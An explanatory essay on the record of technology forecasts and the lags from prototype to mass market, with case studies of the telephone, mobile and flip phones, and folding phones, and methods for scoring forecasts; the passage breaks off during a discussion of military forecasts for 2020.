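# How accurate technology predictions have been, and how long inventions take from prototype to mass market

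## The stages from prototype to mass market

Technology forecasters predict what a machine or method will do and when, and they can be wrong about either. Errors in timing are hard to judge because technologies arrive in stages. Somebody demonstrates a crude version, a firm sells a few, and decades may pass before most homes have one. Whether a forecast of the flip phone got its date right, for instance, depends on whether the forecaster meant when the first one went on sale or when most people owned one. People who use the record of older inventions to guess when AI systems will do some job, and when people will rely on them for it, face the same problem.

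### Five dates

An *idea* is a description of something that nobody has built yet. The *prototype* is the first public demonstration that the technology works, however crudely. Researchers often call this the invention. In *Do Pre-existing Standards and Regulations Hamper or Stimulate the Development and Diffusion*, Ortt and Egyedi traced fifty products from the telegraph to the DVD and dated each invention to the first time someone showed the main components working in practice. Many of these early versions were far from ready to sell.

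*First sale* is the date when people can first buy a product based on the technology, not counting non-commercial trials. *Take-off* is the point when sales or use begin to rise steeply and large-scale production starts. *Mass market* means use by a large share of possible users, a phrase that means very little unless the writer states the share, such as half of households. A *lag* is the number of years between any two of these dates.

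The stages are easier to define than to date. *The pattern of development and diffusion of breakthrough communication technologies* (Ortt and Schoormans, 2004) gives 1843 for the first fax patent and 1847 for the first transfer of an image. 1847 is the safer date for the prototype because a patent can describe a machine that does not work yet, but 1843 is also defensible. Take-off is harder to date, so Ortt and Schoormans give only the decade in which use rose significantly.

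### The S-curve

The share of people who use a successful technology usually follows an S-curve over time, rising slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelling off. *Developments in the innovation phase* (Dees, 2019) summarises the standard explanation, from Everett Rogers's work on how innovations spread. Each new user makes the product more visible to others, so adoption speeds up. Once about half the market has the product, adoption slows because fewer potential users are left.

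The simplest mathematical version is the logistic curve. If *s* is the share of people using the technology and *K* is the highest share it will ever reach, the yearly growth in *s* is *r* × *s* × (1 − *s*/*K*), where *r* is a constant that sets the speed. Growth is roughly exponential while *s* is small, because the term in brackets is close to 1, and slows to a stop as *s* nears *K* and that term approaches zero. If *K* is 100%, going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/*r* years.

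Tech Brew's *Tech Adoption Rates Keep Getting Steeper* (2019), using data from Our World in Data, reports that the telephone took 66 years to go from 10% to 90% of American households and colour television took 19. On a logistic curve, those intervals imply an *r* of about 0.07 for the telephone and 0.23 for colour television. The share of homes with a telephone would then have grown by about 7% a year in the early years, and the share with colour television by about 26%. Real adoption curves are less smooth, but The Geography of Transport Systems' *US Household Penetration of Telecommunications, 1920-2025* describes the logistic shape as typical for communication technologies in American homes.

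The curve is much less useful at the start, because *K* is unknown then and can change later. In Dees's example, the television industry once put the market at one set per household, but by 2010 the average American household had 2.93. He also points out that a smooth national curve combines many firms, several product generations and many places. It hides the many companies whose sales rose a little and then collapsed. Measuring from 10% of households also leaves out everything before that point, which for some technologies is most of the time from prototype to mass market.

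### Three phases

Ortt and Schoormans wanted to include those missing years, so they divided the histories of the telegraph, the telephone, the fax, radio and television into three phases each.

The *innovation phase* runs from prototype to first sale. Inventors, universities and research institutes, often with public money, turn a crude demonstration into something a customer might pay for. In the five cases this took between one and sixteen years. The *market adaptation phase* runs from first sale to take-off and mostly lasts a decade or more. The *market stabilisation phase* runs from take-off until something else replaces the technology. By then one basic design dominates, and firms compete on price and features. In this model, the familiar S-curve fits only this last phase.

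In the adaptation phase, sales tend to start, stop and start again somewhere else instead of climbing slowly. The fax is the extreme case. A commercial service opened between Lyon and Paris in 1863. In 1911 newspapers were sending pictures by fax between Berlin, London and Paris. In the late 1930s American enthusiasts promoted radio receivers that would print a newspaper in the home, but the public did not take to them. Several products were launched and abandoned before use took off in Japan around 1960, roughly a century after the first commercial service. It took off there because the rival telex machine could send only a limited set of characters, and written Japanese has thousands. European offices followed about ten years later.

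In *A technological innovation system framework to formulate niche introduction strategies for companies*, Ortt and Kamp (2022) give a convincing explanation of why the path to the mass market is so erratic. Large-scale use requires adequate performance, an acceptable price, a way to manufacture in volume, complementary products, suppliers, informed customers and rules that permit the product. If one of these is missing, the product can't reach the mass market, but a small group of buyers may not need the missing piece. Solar cells generated electricity poorly in the 1930s, so companies sold them as light meters for photographers. They powered radios on satellites in the 1950s and became a mainstream source of electricity only from the late 1970s. The inventors of an ultra-strong plastic fibre could at first make it only by stirring a solution with a stick, but surgeons used it in microsurgery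 about a decade before anyone could produce it in bulk.

Each of these small uses has its own adoption curve, which can end without giving much indication of how the next use will fare. Firms that might make complementary products wait for a critical mass of users, while users wait for those products. Nobody knows yet which design will win, either. Ortt and Schoormans mention a company that built a large automated plant for germanium transistors just as silicon was becoming the standard. According to *Exploring the Evolution of Innovation Systems*, a Delft thesis that builds on the phase model, 47% of the companies that create radically new technologies fail before large-scale use begins.

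Not every product goes through every phase. Ortt and Egyedi report an adaptation phase in 80% of cases. Medicines often need many years of development and then spread quickly as soon as they pass the last step. Alfred Nobel's dynamite was on the market within a year of its invention and skipped both early phases. Mechanical television never reached the third phase because electronic television replaced it first.

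That last example points to a weakness in the model. Ortt and Schoormans built it from five technologies that all succeeded, then explained the poor sales of newer ones, such as videoconferencing and videotex (an information and shopping service over the telephone line), by placing them in the adaptation phase. Videoconferencing later took off, while videotex gave way to the web, but in 2004 the model offered no way to tell which would succeed. Ortt and Schoormans come close to conceding this, since they think one can to some extent predict that an adaptation phase will occur, but much less its course or outcome.

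### How long did the telephone take?

Even for an invention as well documented as the telephone, Ortt and Schoormans give two figures for the lag from prototype to first sale. The lag is 14 years if the inventor was Philipp Reis, a German schoolteacher whose demonstration they date to 1863, and one year if it was Alexander Graham Bell, who demonstrated his telephone in 1876. Both figures count to the start of commercial use in 1877.

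1863 is probably the wrong year. The Museum for Communication Frankfurt's *The Horse Does Not Eat Cucumber Salad* dates Reis's first public demonstration to 26 October 1861, and *Philipp Reis's telephone in Aberdeen* (Reid and Ronke, 2018) also gives 1861. Starting from 1861 lengthens the interval from 14 years to 16.

In Reis's transmitter, sound shook a membrane that opened and closed an electrical contact. This reproduced pitch well enough to transmit melodies, but speech also depends on the finer shape of the sound wave, and loud sounds broke the circuit. Reid and Ronke retell a test in which a listener at the 1861 event spoke nonsense into the machine to make sure Reis wasn't reciting from memory. Reis heard "The sun is made of copper" as "the sun is made of sugar", and caught only the beginning of a sentence about a horse that eats no cucumber salad. Science Museum's *Reis telephone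 transmitter, 1863* says the device could transmit fragments of speech but was too inefficient for practical use. It was a prototype for sending sound by wire, but not for telephone conversation. Bell's first transmitted sentence, which Harvard Mathematics Department's *Bell's First phone call* dates to 10 March 1876, has the better claim to be that prototype.

The date of first sale is also ambiguous. According to Google Arts & Culture's *Transmitter and receiver by Philipp Reis*, a Frankfurt mechanic named Albert produced and sold a small series of Reis's instruments from 1863 onward. A London instrument maker bought one in 1863. On a strict reading, the telephone was therefore on sale two years after its prototype, although nobody could hold a two-way conversation on it. The Los Angeles Times' *Wiring the World / The New Age of Global Telecommunications* reports that the Cambridge waterworks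 board bought the first Bell telephone in May 1877, but *Tom Farley's Landline Telephone History* describes how Bell's backer Gardiner Hubbard decided to lease telephones instead of selling them. It is more sensible to count a lease as a sale, because counting only outright sales would exclude most of the early business, including the 3,000 telephones that, according to IEEE's *Alexander Graham Bell*, the company had leased by the end of 1877.

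The telephone's early uses were small, as one would expect from the phase model. Some customers used it as a burglar alarm. *First Commercial Telephone Exchange* describes others who leased a pair of telephones to connect two fixed places, such as a home and a business, and hired a contractor to string the wire between them. The first commercial exchange, which let subscribers reach one another, opened in New Haven in January 1878.

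For the far end of the story, Lansing City Pulse's *4 charts that show how much the role of phones has changed* estimates that 35% of American households had a telephone by 1920. With that as a (low) mass-market threshold, the possible lags in years are:

| Counting from | Reis's instruments on sale (1863) | Bell's telephones on sale (1877) | About 35% of US households (1920) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reis's demonstration (1861) | 2 | 16 | 59 |
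| Reis, as dated by Ortt and Schoormans (1863) | 0 | 14 | 57 |
| Bell's demonstration (1876) | – | 1 | 44 |

The table omits take-off because its date is so doubtful. Ortt and Schoormans place the telephone's take-off after the Second World War, but by then well over a third of American homes had had a telephone for a generation. They may have had other countries in mind or used a stricter definition of "steep".

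### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast needs an event, a stage, a place, a date and a probability before anyone can judge it right, early or late. Most published predictions lack at least one of these.

A predicted event has to be specific enough that people who disagree about the technology would agree on whether it had happened. For example, the prediction that a wire would carry sound came true in 1861, but carrying a conversation took until 1876.

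A forecast's accuracy depends just as much on which stage it refers to. Suppose someone in 1965 had forecast that plasma screens would "arrive" in 1975. Ortt and Egyedi date the plasma screen's prototype to 1964, its first sale to 1971 and its large-scale production to 2001. If "arrive" meant first sale, the forecast date was four years too late. If it meant large-scale production, the date was 26 years too early. The same forecast for cellular telephones would have been eight years too early on either reading, because their first sale and large-scale production both date to 1983.

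A forecast of when a technology will take off has to name a place. For example, a forecast that the fax would take off by 1965 was right for Japan and wrong for Europe. A forecast of when a technology will reach the mass market also has to specify whose use counts, because a country can reach half of households years before or after it reaches half of adults.

A forecast that something will happen by 1990 is correct whether it happens in 1989 or in 1965, so the forecast can't be wrong by giving too late a date. To allow for errors in both directions, a forecaster can give a range, or one date with a low probability and a later one with a high probability. Forecasts need numerical probabilities because "could" and "may well" are compatible with every outcome. A single result seldom refutes a 70% forecast, but if only a third of a long list of 70% forecasts came true, that is evidence that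 the probabilities were too high.

A forecaster in 1970 could have made a checkable prediction by giving a 70% chance that, by the end of 1985, half of US households would use a microwave oven at least once a week.

### Capability and deployment

That microwave forecast is a *deployment forecast*, which gives a date by which a stated share of people or firms will use a system for some task. A *capability forecast* gives the date when some system will first be able to do the task at all. For the microwave oven, it would have given the year by which a machine could heat a plate of food with radio waves in a few minutes. One working oven in a laboratory is enough to settle a capability forecast, whatever the oven's price or size, but settling the deployment forecast requires a survey of kitchens.

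People easily confuse the date of a prototype with the date of mass use, usually because they watch a demonstration and then picture the invention in every home. The marketing scholar Steven Schnaars, quoted by Ortt and Schoormans, found that microwave ovens and video recorders, which he counted among the most successful innovations, each took more than twenty years to catch on in a large market. The delay also varies too much for a forecaster to predict mass use by adding a standard number of years to the prototype date. In Ortt and Egyedi's data, the time from prototype to the start of large-scale use was about one year for dynamite, 21 years for the cellular telephone and 37 years for the plasma screen.

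## Checking the flip-phone forecast against the record

There doesn't seem to be a documented forecast from the 1990s that mentions the flip phone, and without one, we can't judge how accurately people then predicted it. One may appear in Elon University's collection of early-1990s predictions about the internet, which draws on texts, speeches and broadcasts. But the forecasts that people still quote from that decade are about pocket computers, wrist telephones and "personal communicators".

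Motorola's MicroTAC, a mobile phone with a folding flap, went on sale in 1989, so anyone who predicted flip phones in the 1990s was either describing an existing product or predicting that a large share of people would own one. However, PhoneArena (2022) reports that many people consider Motorola's StarTAC of 1996, a small clamshell with the earpiece in its lid, the first "true" flip phone. By that definition, someone who described a pocket-sized clamshell in 1993 could still claim to have predicted the flip phone before it went on sale.

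### Pocket telephones without dates

Forecasts of a pocket telephone are much older. A 1919 cartoon by W. K. Haselden in *The Mirror*, reproduced in *What If We All Had Pocket Telephones* (2022), shows pocket phones ringing at awkward moments. According to Mind Matters (2022), the inventor Nikola Tesla said in 1926 that people would one day carry a telephone in a vest pocket. In 1953 Mark Sullivan, the president of a Californian telephone company, told an audience in Pasadena that people would carry the telephone "perhaps as we carry a watch today". He thought they would be able to see each other on it, and that it might translate for them. Snopes' *Is This Cellphone Prediction from 1953 Real?* (2019) found reports of his prediction in several newspapers of the time.

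Sullivan was right about nearly everything, but he, Haselden and Tesla gave no dates, so the timing of their forecasts can't be checked.

Frederick Huntsman, a telephone company manager in Mansfield, Ohio, came closer to giving one. Snopes' *Did 1963 Newspaper Anticipate Phones That Fit in a Pocket?* quotes him telling a local paper in April 1963 that the pocket telephone existed in the laboratory but was "far in the future – commercially". The first handheld mobile phone went on sale 20 years later, and the StarTAC 33 years later. His description was fair, though "far in the future" is too vague to score precisely.

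People often add *Star Trek* to this list, but a prop in a story set centuries in the future isn't a forecast about the 1990s. Scientific American points out how closely the flip phone resembled the communicators in the original series, which ran from 1966 to 1969, and adds that phones looked like that "for about 30 years". That figure is too high, since only 18 years separate the MicroTAC from the first iPhone.

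### What forecasters in the 1990s described

The most famous 1990s forecast of a pocket device is Bill Gates's "wallet PC", from his book *The Road Ahead* (November 1995). Quartz summarises it as a wallet-sized computer that would show messages and schedules, send e-mail and faxes, store hundreds of photographs, find its position by GPS and connect wirelessly to a global network. Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007.

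Quartz concludes that Gates had the concept right and the timing "somewhat off", but it gives no predicted date to check. It also counts two details against him. Gates expected video on mobile devices to stay expensive for some time, which is too vague to score. He thought future phones would look "more or less like today's phones", which was wrong about the glass screens that followed the iPhone but wasn't a bad forecast for the flip-phone years before them.

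The wallet PC forecast skips the flip phone. The first StarTAC, which came out a few months after the book, could make calls and receive text messages but couldn't send them. But some of the wallet PC's features already existed. According to *What If We All Had Pocket Telephones*, in 1992 IBM had introduced the Simon, a bulky phone with a touch screen and e-mail.

Other writers made similar predictions. Elon University quotes Bill Eager, who in 1994 imagined a "smart phone" for reading e-mail in the car and a separate pocket-sized digital assistant for walking around a foreign city. He predicted the functions correctly but expected them to need two devices. In November 1992 The Christian Science Monitor's *1900s End as They Began* predicted a portable phone that would work anywhere in the United States. Such a phone arguably existed already, since WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History*, a company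 history hosted by a wireless research laboratory at Rutgers University, dates automatic national roaming to 1990. Inverse's *"Star Trek" Tribble Creator Perfectly Predicted iPhone in 1999* credits the novelist David Gerrold with foreseeing a box less than an inch thick and smaller than a deck of cards. Phones did become that thin, but most are now much longer than a deck of cards.

A few forecasts did have dates. *Once upon a time, here are some technological expectations in early 1990s* (2011) lists a 1995 prediction by Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, of a wrist-mounted television, computer and telephone in five years. Quartz dates the first mainstream smartwatches to about 2013, so Negroponte was about 13 years too early. The 2011 paper also lists Lundberg's 1991 forecast of "a global personal communicator" by 2010. That might mean a phone with international roaming,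 a satellite phone or an iPhone, and Lundberg would have been right on at least some of these readings.

*Phone Stuff* looks back at *Future Stuff*, a book that gave odds, a year and a price for each of its predictions, which makes them easy to check. *Future Stuff* put the chance of a holographic telephone being on sale by 1999 at 5%, with a price of $2,000 in 1989 dollars. Nobody was selling one in 1999, as one would expect at those odds.

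### The dates, prices and lags

The forecasts above are mostly about what a phone would do. Judging a forecast of mass use also requires knowing how many phones people bought and when.

Martin Cooper built the first handheld mobile phone at Motorola in 1973. Commercial cellular service began in the United States in October 1983, and Motorola's DynaTAC, the first commercial handheld phone, went on sale the same year. RCR Wireless News reports that fewer than 50,000 customers had signed up by early 1984. A 1999 article reprinted in Hill (2020), *Recapping the first 15 years of cellular*, gives 1 million subscribers less than four years after the launch, more than 13 million after ten years, and over 60 million by early 1999. Sisodia, a business professor, put the number at 20 million in about 1994. Time's *In 1980 Motorola Had No Idea Where the Phone Market Would Be* gives 109 million for 2000,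 citing the US Federal Communications Commission.

The record of prices is less complete. BRG's *When Mobile Telephones Had Steering Wheels* says that a typical customer in the early 1980s paid $3,000 for the setup, $45 a month, and between 24 and 40 cents a minute. At those rates, 100 minutes of calls would have brought the monthly bill to about $70 to $85. PhoneArena gives the StarTAC's price as $1,000.

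| Event | Year | Price | US subscribers | Years since prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld prototype | 1973 | not for sale | no cellular service | 0 |
| First sale of a handheld phone | 1983 | $3,000 setup, $45 a month, plus calls | under 50,000 (early 1984) | 10 |
| MicroTAC on sale | 1989 | – | between 1 and 13 million | 16 |
| StarTAC on sale | 1996 | $1,000 | between 20 and 60 million | 23 |
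| Half of US adults have a mobile phone | 2000 | – | 109 million | 27 |

The last row comes from Gallup's *Misjudging Cellphone Adoption* (2018), which looks back at a survey from 30 March to 2 April 2000 in which 50% of American adults said they had a mobile phone. The share may have reached 50% a little earlier. The FCC's count of 109 million is roughly consistent with the survey, because it equals about 40% of the whole population and few children had phones at the time.

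The lag from prototype to first sale was therefore 10 years, and it took another 17 years for half of adults to own a mobile phone. Half of adults owned a mobile phone of any kind 11 years after the MicroTAC, the first folding phone. There is no such date for folding phones because the poll didn't record the shape of people's phones.

The poll can still settle some forecasts. Suppose someone in 1990 had predicted that half of American adults would own a flip phone by the spring of 2000. Only half owned any mobile phone by then, and some of those phones didn't fold, so the forecast would have been wrong. If they had said "mobile phone" instead, the forecast would have been right almost to the month. Specifying a flip phone makes the prediction more vivid but less likely to come true.

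How long mobile phones took to spread also depends on the starting point, as it did for the telephone. The first commercial mobile phones were car phones, which AT&T began to offer in St. Louis in 1946. Mobile phones reached half of adults 54 years after that. Ortt and Egyedi's figure of 21 years from prototype to large-scale production implies a prototype in about 1962, long before handheld phones existed.

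Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) compare the histories of 13 technologies in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* and estimate that the mobile phone took 29 years to become widespread. They count from 1970, when AT&T's Bell Labs presented the concept of mobile telephony, to 1999, and put market introduction in 1983. For most of the other technologies, they count from a laboratory test. A presented concept is closer to an idea than to a prototype, and counting from Cooper's handset instead would shorten the interval to 26 years.

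They define "widespread" as 20% of the highest number ever in use. The highest number in their data for American mobile phones is 377 million subscriptions, in 2015, so the threshold is about 75 million. Because there were more subscriptions than people in 2015, that threshold equals more than a quarter of the 1999 population, which is why their date is so close to the one for half of adults.

Their arithmetic has a small error. They put subscriptions in 1999 at 83 million, or 0.25 per person in a population of 273 million, but 0.25 per person would be only 68 million, which is below the threshold. The 83 million is probably right, since it falls between the 60 million of early 1999 and the 109 million of 2000. Even if it is wrong, subscriptions were growing so fast that the error could move the date by only about a year.

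### Why the first sale waited until 1983

For most of the time before 1983, the main obstacle was a shortage of radio frequencies. According to American Heritage's *Cell Phone Revolution*, the 1946 service in St. Louis had six channels, later cut to three. Each channel could carry one conversation at a time, so a few callers could use up a city's capacity, and the service couldn't have reached a mass market. The equipment weighed about 80 pounds and filled part of the car, but waiting lists formed in all 26 cities that had the service. American Heritage says that no one in 1946 saw mobile telephony as a mass market.

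Engineers at Bell Labs worked out the solution in 1947. Their plan divided a city into small cells, each with its own low-power transmitter. Two callers a few miles apart could then use the same frequency without interfering with each other, so the same frequencies could carry far more calls. The network would pass a call from one transmitter to the next as the car moved. But a cellular system still needs a good number of channels to start with, and the FCC had not set them aside.

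The FCC took up the question in earnest in 1968. Television broadcasters, who stood to lose some of their frequencies, fought the plan hard. After two days of oral argument in 1969, the FCC decided in May 1970 to reallocate 115 megahertz to mobile radio, including 64 for cellular telephones. AT&T submitted its technical proposal in December 1971, 24 years after the idea of the cell was conceived.

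The FCC had reserved the frequencies three years before Cooper's prototype, so the lack of an allocation can't explain the ten years between the prototype and the first sale. Some of that time went on rules and licences, and Sisodia dates the start of wide commercial service to the FCC's licence lottery in 1983. The rest went on engineering. Motorola reportedly spent $100 million turning a one-kilogram prototype into the DynaTAC, which still ran for only half an hour after ten hours of charging. Thousands of people joined the waiting list anyway. It's hard to say whether regulation or engineering would have delayed the first sale longer if the other had gone faster.

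### The 900,000 subscribers

The best-known story about forecasting the mobile phone describes an error in the other direction, an underestimate. In the version in WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, AT&T hired the consultancy McKinsey in 1980 to estimate the market. McKinsey projected 900,000 American subscribers by 2000 and concluded that the technology was not worth pursuing. The actual number was 109 million, about 120 times as many.

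Sources disagree about who made the forecast and what market it covered. The So What? newsletter's *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* (2024) gives the same 900,000 as a forecast for the whole world. The McKinsey report doesn't seem to be public. Two other accounts credit the number to AT&T. WINLAB's history says Craig McCaw, a cable television operator, came across it in 1981 in projections AT&T had filed with the FCC, and doesn't mention McKinsey. Sisodia, the earliest of the four, says the forecast came from Bell Labs.

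These accounts don't necessarily contradict each other, because AT&T could have paid McKinsey for the number and then filed it as its own. AT&T very probably expected about 900,000 American subscribers by 2000. McKinsey's involvement is plausible but unproven. The worldwide version looks like a garbled retelling, since the other three accounts all refer to the United States. A copy of the FCC filing would settle most of these questions.

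The lesson usually drawn from the story, that a bad forecast made AT&T give up on mobile phones, has even weaker support. RCR Wireless News links AT&T's decision to give up its cellular holdings to the industry's low expectations, but the federal government was breaking up AT&T at the time, which gave the company other reasons to part with the business. AT&T later paid heavily to return to it. WINLAB's history reports that AT&T bought a third of McCaw's company for $3.8 billion in 1992 and agreed to a full merger, worth $11.5 billion, the following year.

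McCaw had read the same forecast and drawn the opposite conclusion. Licences then cost about $4.50 for each person living in the area they covered, and he decided that even 900,000 subscribers would make them a bargain. The forecast was too low by a factor of 120, but it was good enough for him to decide whether to buy licences. He used AT&T's data to persuade banks to accept licences as collateral for loans. In 1989 he paid $350 per person for a rival's licences.

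Whether McKinsey was involved matters little to the wider record, because better-documented forecasts from those years were just as low. *Time* found one in the November 1980 issue of *Electronic Business*, in which Motorola projected 207,399 phones in ten large American markets for 2000. The article doesn't make clear whether this means phones sold that year, phones sold in total or subscribers. *Time* says the actual number of users was 400 times as high, but dividing that number by the forecast gives about 525, and the comparison is between ten markets and the whole country. Even if those ten markets had only a fifth of the country's users, Motorola's forecast was too low by a factor of about 100.

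| Forecast for the United States | Made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 207,399 phones in ten markets in 2000 (Motorola) | 1980 | 109 million users nationwide |
| 900,000 subscribers by 2000 (AT&T) | by 1981 | passed in about 1987 |
| Over 2 million subscribers by 2000 (Donald Porter) | 1984 | 109 million |
| Under 1 million subscribers by 1990 (many early estimates) | early years of the industry | passed 1 million by 1987 |
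| 25 million subscribers by 1997 (analysts) | 1993 | about 20 million by 1994 |

Porter was a marketing director at the carrier Telephone and Data Systems, and RCR Wireless News says his claim seemed boastful at the time. His forecast of "over 2 million" was technically correct, but the actual figure was 109 million.

According to Hill's reprint, the analysts of 1993 joked about how badly earlier forecasters had underestimated the market while making the same mistake themselves. Sisodia reports that subscriptions grew by 46% in 1993. Another year of growth at a similar rate would have taken subscriptions from 20 million in 1994 to more than 25 million, well before 1997.

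People who knew the industry well were so far off partly because they were forecasting a different product. The 1980 article predicted that car phones would make up most of the market, and that pocket phones might matter one day if someone could get them to work indoors. According to Hill's reprint, many early estimates were also based simply on the assumption that 1% or 2% of people would subscribe. That wasn't a foolish assumption when the setup cost $3,000.

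The bigger mistake was to treat the price and the number of sellers as fixed. Time blames Motorola's miss partly on economies of scale, which made handsets and service cheaper, and partly on the competition that followed the breakup of AT&T. By 1999, over 60% of Americans could choose between five wireless carriers, according to the head of the industry's trade association in Hill's reprint. The networks also had to improve. BRG says that an analogue tower could handle only about forty calls at once, and that carriers needed digital technology to fit more callers into each channel.

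Later forecasts were more accurate. Gregson, in *Lehman Brothers Revises Wireless Growth Estimates for the Positive*, reports that the investment bank raised its forecast of American wireless use in 2007 from 50% to 70%, and expected use to reach 50% by 2002. According to WINLAB's history, subscriptions were nearing 50% of the population at about that time. But the bank was extrapolating from steep growth that was already visible, while AT&T and Motorola had no sales to go on in 1980.

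Customers were not much better at predicting their own behaviour. In Gallup's poll of 2000, 23% of adults said they would never get a mobile phone, including 18% of those under 30. By 2018 only 5% of Americans were without one. Some of the older people who said never had died without getting one, but Gallup points out that this can't account for the whole gap. It also notes that the people who said no in 2000 were turning down a device for making calls. They couldn't have known that phones would later handle their e-mail, maps and banking.

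### The folding screen

The error reversed again with the folding-screen phone, which people predicted too early. In *Stop Trying to Make the Foldable Phone Happen*, published in *Fortune*, Meyer (2018) complained that people had declared folding screens imminent every year from 2013 to 2017 and were now doing so again. He wrote this on 1 November 2018, just after the company Royole had shown a phone that looked to him like a prototype.

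The prototype's date depends on what counts as a phone. Meyer accepted that bendable displays had worked for quite some time, but a display that bends in a laboratory may not survive two years of folding in a phone, and he doubted that anyone could promise it would. Royole's demonstration shows that a working phone with a folding screen existed by 2018, and the screen technology is older.

The date of first sale has a similar problem. ZTE's Axon M, which folded in half but used two ordinary screens joined by a hinge, was on sale before Meyer's article came out. If the screen itself has to fold, a better date is 2019, when Samsung began to sell the Galaxy Fold. By that stricter definition, the forecasters of 2013 were about six years early and those of 2017 about two. Each new round of predictions was closer to the truth than the last, but forecasters hadn't necessarily become better at predicting,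 since people who say "soon" every year will eventually be right. They said it every year from 2013 to 2018, and only in the last of those six years were they within about a year of the Galaxy Fold. A forecaster who gave the folding phone a one-in-six chance each year would therefore have done better than one who kept announcing it.

Meyer's forecast has held up better than his headline. He accepted that manufacturers might soon try to sell folding phones and doubted only whether people would buy them. He argued that the phones would be bulky and possibly fragile, and that ordinary phone screens were already large enough to reduce demand for small tablets. The Axon M had sold poorly, although he conceded that one product was weak evidence against a whole category.

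His doubt about mass use still held in 2022. PhoneArena wrote that year that most people were carrying "common rectangles", and described folding phones as the cutting edge. Samsung's Galaxy Z Flip 3 had a base price of $1,000, the same in dollars as the StarTAC 26 years earlier, and so much less after inflation. Judging his doubt today would require the share of phones in use in 2026 that have a folding screen, which launch coverage and price lists don't provide. The history of the mobile phone is a reason not to settle the question too early. In 1990, seven years after it first went on sale, it had passed 1 million American subscribers but was still years away from 13 million, and most forecasters expected the market to stay small.

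## How accurate past technology forecasts have been, and how to score them

Some forecasts of the mobile phone were far too cautious and others were years too early, so selected examples can make forecasters look either timid or reckless. Finding out how accurate forecasters usually are requires grading every forecast a source made, including the forgotten ones. Few researchers have done this for technology. Success rates in the best-known studies range from 14% to 76%, largely because the graders defined success differently.

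### A scoring procedure

A grader first chooses a source, such as a book or an expert survey, and copies out every prediction in it. They write down what would count as success for each prediction before looking up what happened, because someone who already has the iPhone in mind can easily interpret "pocket computer" in the author's favor.

The grader should exclude vague predictions and report how many were excluded. Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group warned against vague forecasts in a 2012 study for the US Defense Department, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Several people should then grade the remaining predictions independently. If their scores differ widely, the predictions are probably ambiguous and the final percentage is less reliable.

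A list of hits and misses leaves out how wrong each date was. The timing error is the year when something happened minus the year the forecaster gave, so a positive error means the forecast date was too early. Nicholas Negroponte's forecast of a wrist computer has an error of +13 years. AT&T's forecast of 900,000 subscribers by 2000 has an error of −13, because the industry passed that number in about 1987. The two errors average zero, although each forecast was off by about 13 years. A grader therefore needs to report the typical size of the errors as well as their direction.

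An error of a given size is also worse in a short forecast than in a long one. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) allowed for this with a rule based on the forecast's horizon, the number of years between making the forecast and the date it gives. As *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) describes the rule, the event had to happen within 30% of the horizon on either side of that date. A ten-year forecast had three years of leeway each way, and Negroponte's five-year forecast would have had a year and a half.

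Cautious predictions also raise a forecaster's hit rate. Dan Luu, who graded several well-known predictors, gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, because Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions and bet against other people's rash ones. To correct for this, one can compare forecasters who predicted the same events at the same time, or ask for probabilities and use the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *p*, the score is (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happens by the stated date and 0 if it doesn't. A lower average is better, and someone who answers 50% every time gets 0.25.

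A forecast's usefulness depends on more than its accuracy, as *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Academies, 2010) points out. AT&T's subscriber forecast was far too low, but it was still useful to Craig McCaw.

### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists one hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) checked the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* and found that fewer than half had arrived on time.

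According to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight experts independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo", a remarkable prediction that came true) through 2 ("Okay") and 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed.

The scale mixes up whether a forecast came true with how impressive it was. If four judges said "Bingo" and the other four said "Not Yet", the average would be exactly 2, and the forecast would pass even though half the panel thought it hadn't happened. Muehlhauser doubts the averaging changed the overall results much, and he is probably right, but it could matter for the ambiguous items. The judges agreed well on direct satellite broadcasts to homes but much less on "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

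About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Three of the four best-rated forecasts concerned cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite broadcasting. Albright's explanation, quoted by Kott and Perconti, is that computing and communication had been getting steadily better and cheaper for some time by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. The four worst forecasts included one about using nuclear explosives for mining and two about human hibernation, where there was no comparable trend.

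It's hard to say whether 45% is a good score without other experts' forecasts of the same hundred items, but Kahn and Wiener expected to do far better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant only that each innovation had a good chance, but rejects this reading because of a second list in the book. Kahn and Wiener describe the 25 "less likely" innovations on that list as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. Innovations on the main list should therefore have had probabilities above 83%.

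If Kahn and Wiener had given each of their hundred forecasts a 90% probability, the 45 or so that came true would each have a Brier score of 0.01 and the others 0.81, for an average of about 0.45. Answering 50% every time would have given them a better (lower) score of 0.25.

### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied forecasts of military technology for 2020. The forecasts came from five authors who wrote between 1991 and 2000, including an Army intelligence officer whose forecasts appeared in an adventure novel. After dropping statements too vague to grade, Kott and Perconti had 81 forecasts left.

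Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements they felt qualified to judge. They mostly gave a 0 or a 1, with partial credit for forecasts that were half right. They gave full marks if, by 2020, some technologically developed country had a complete system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because armies often wait for a war before they buy new equipment in quantity. The standard measures something close to first sale rather than mass use.

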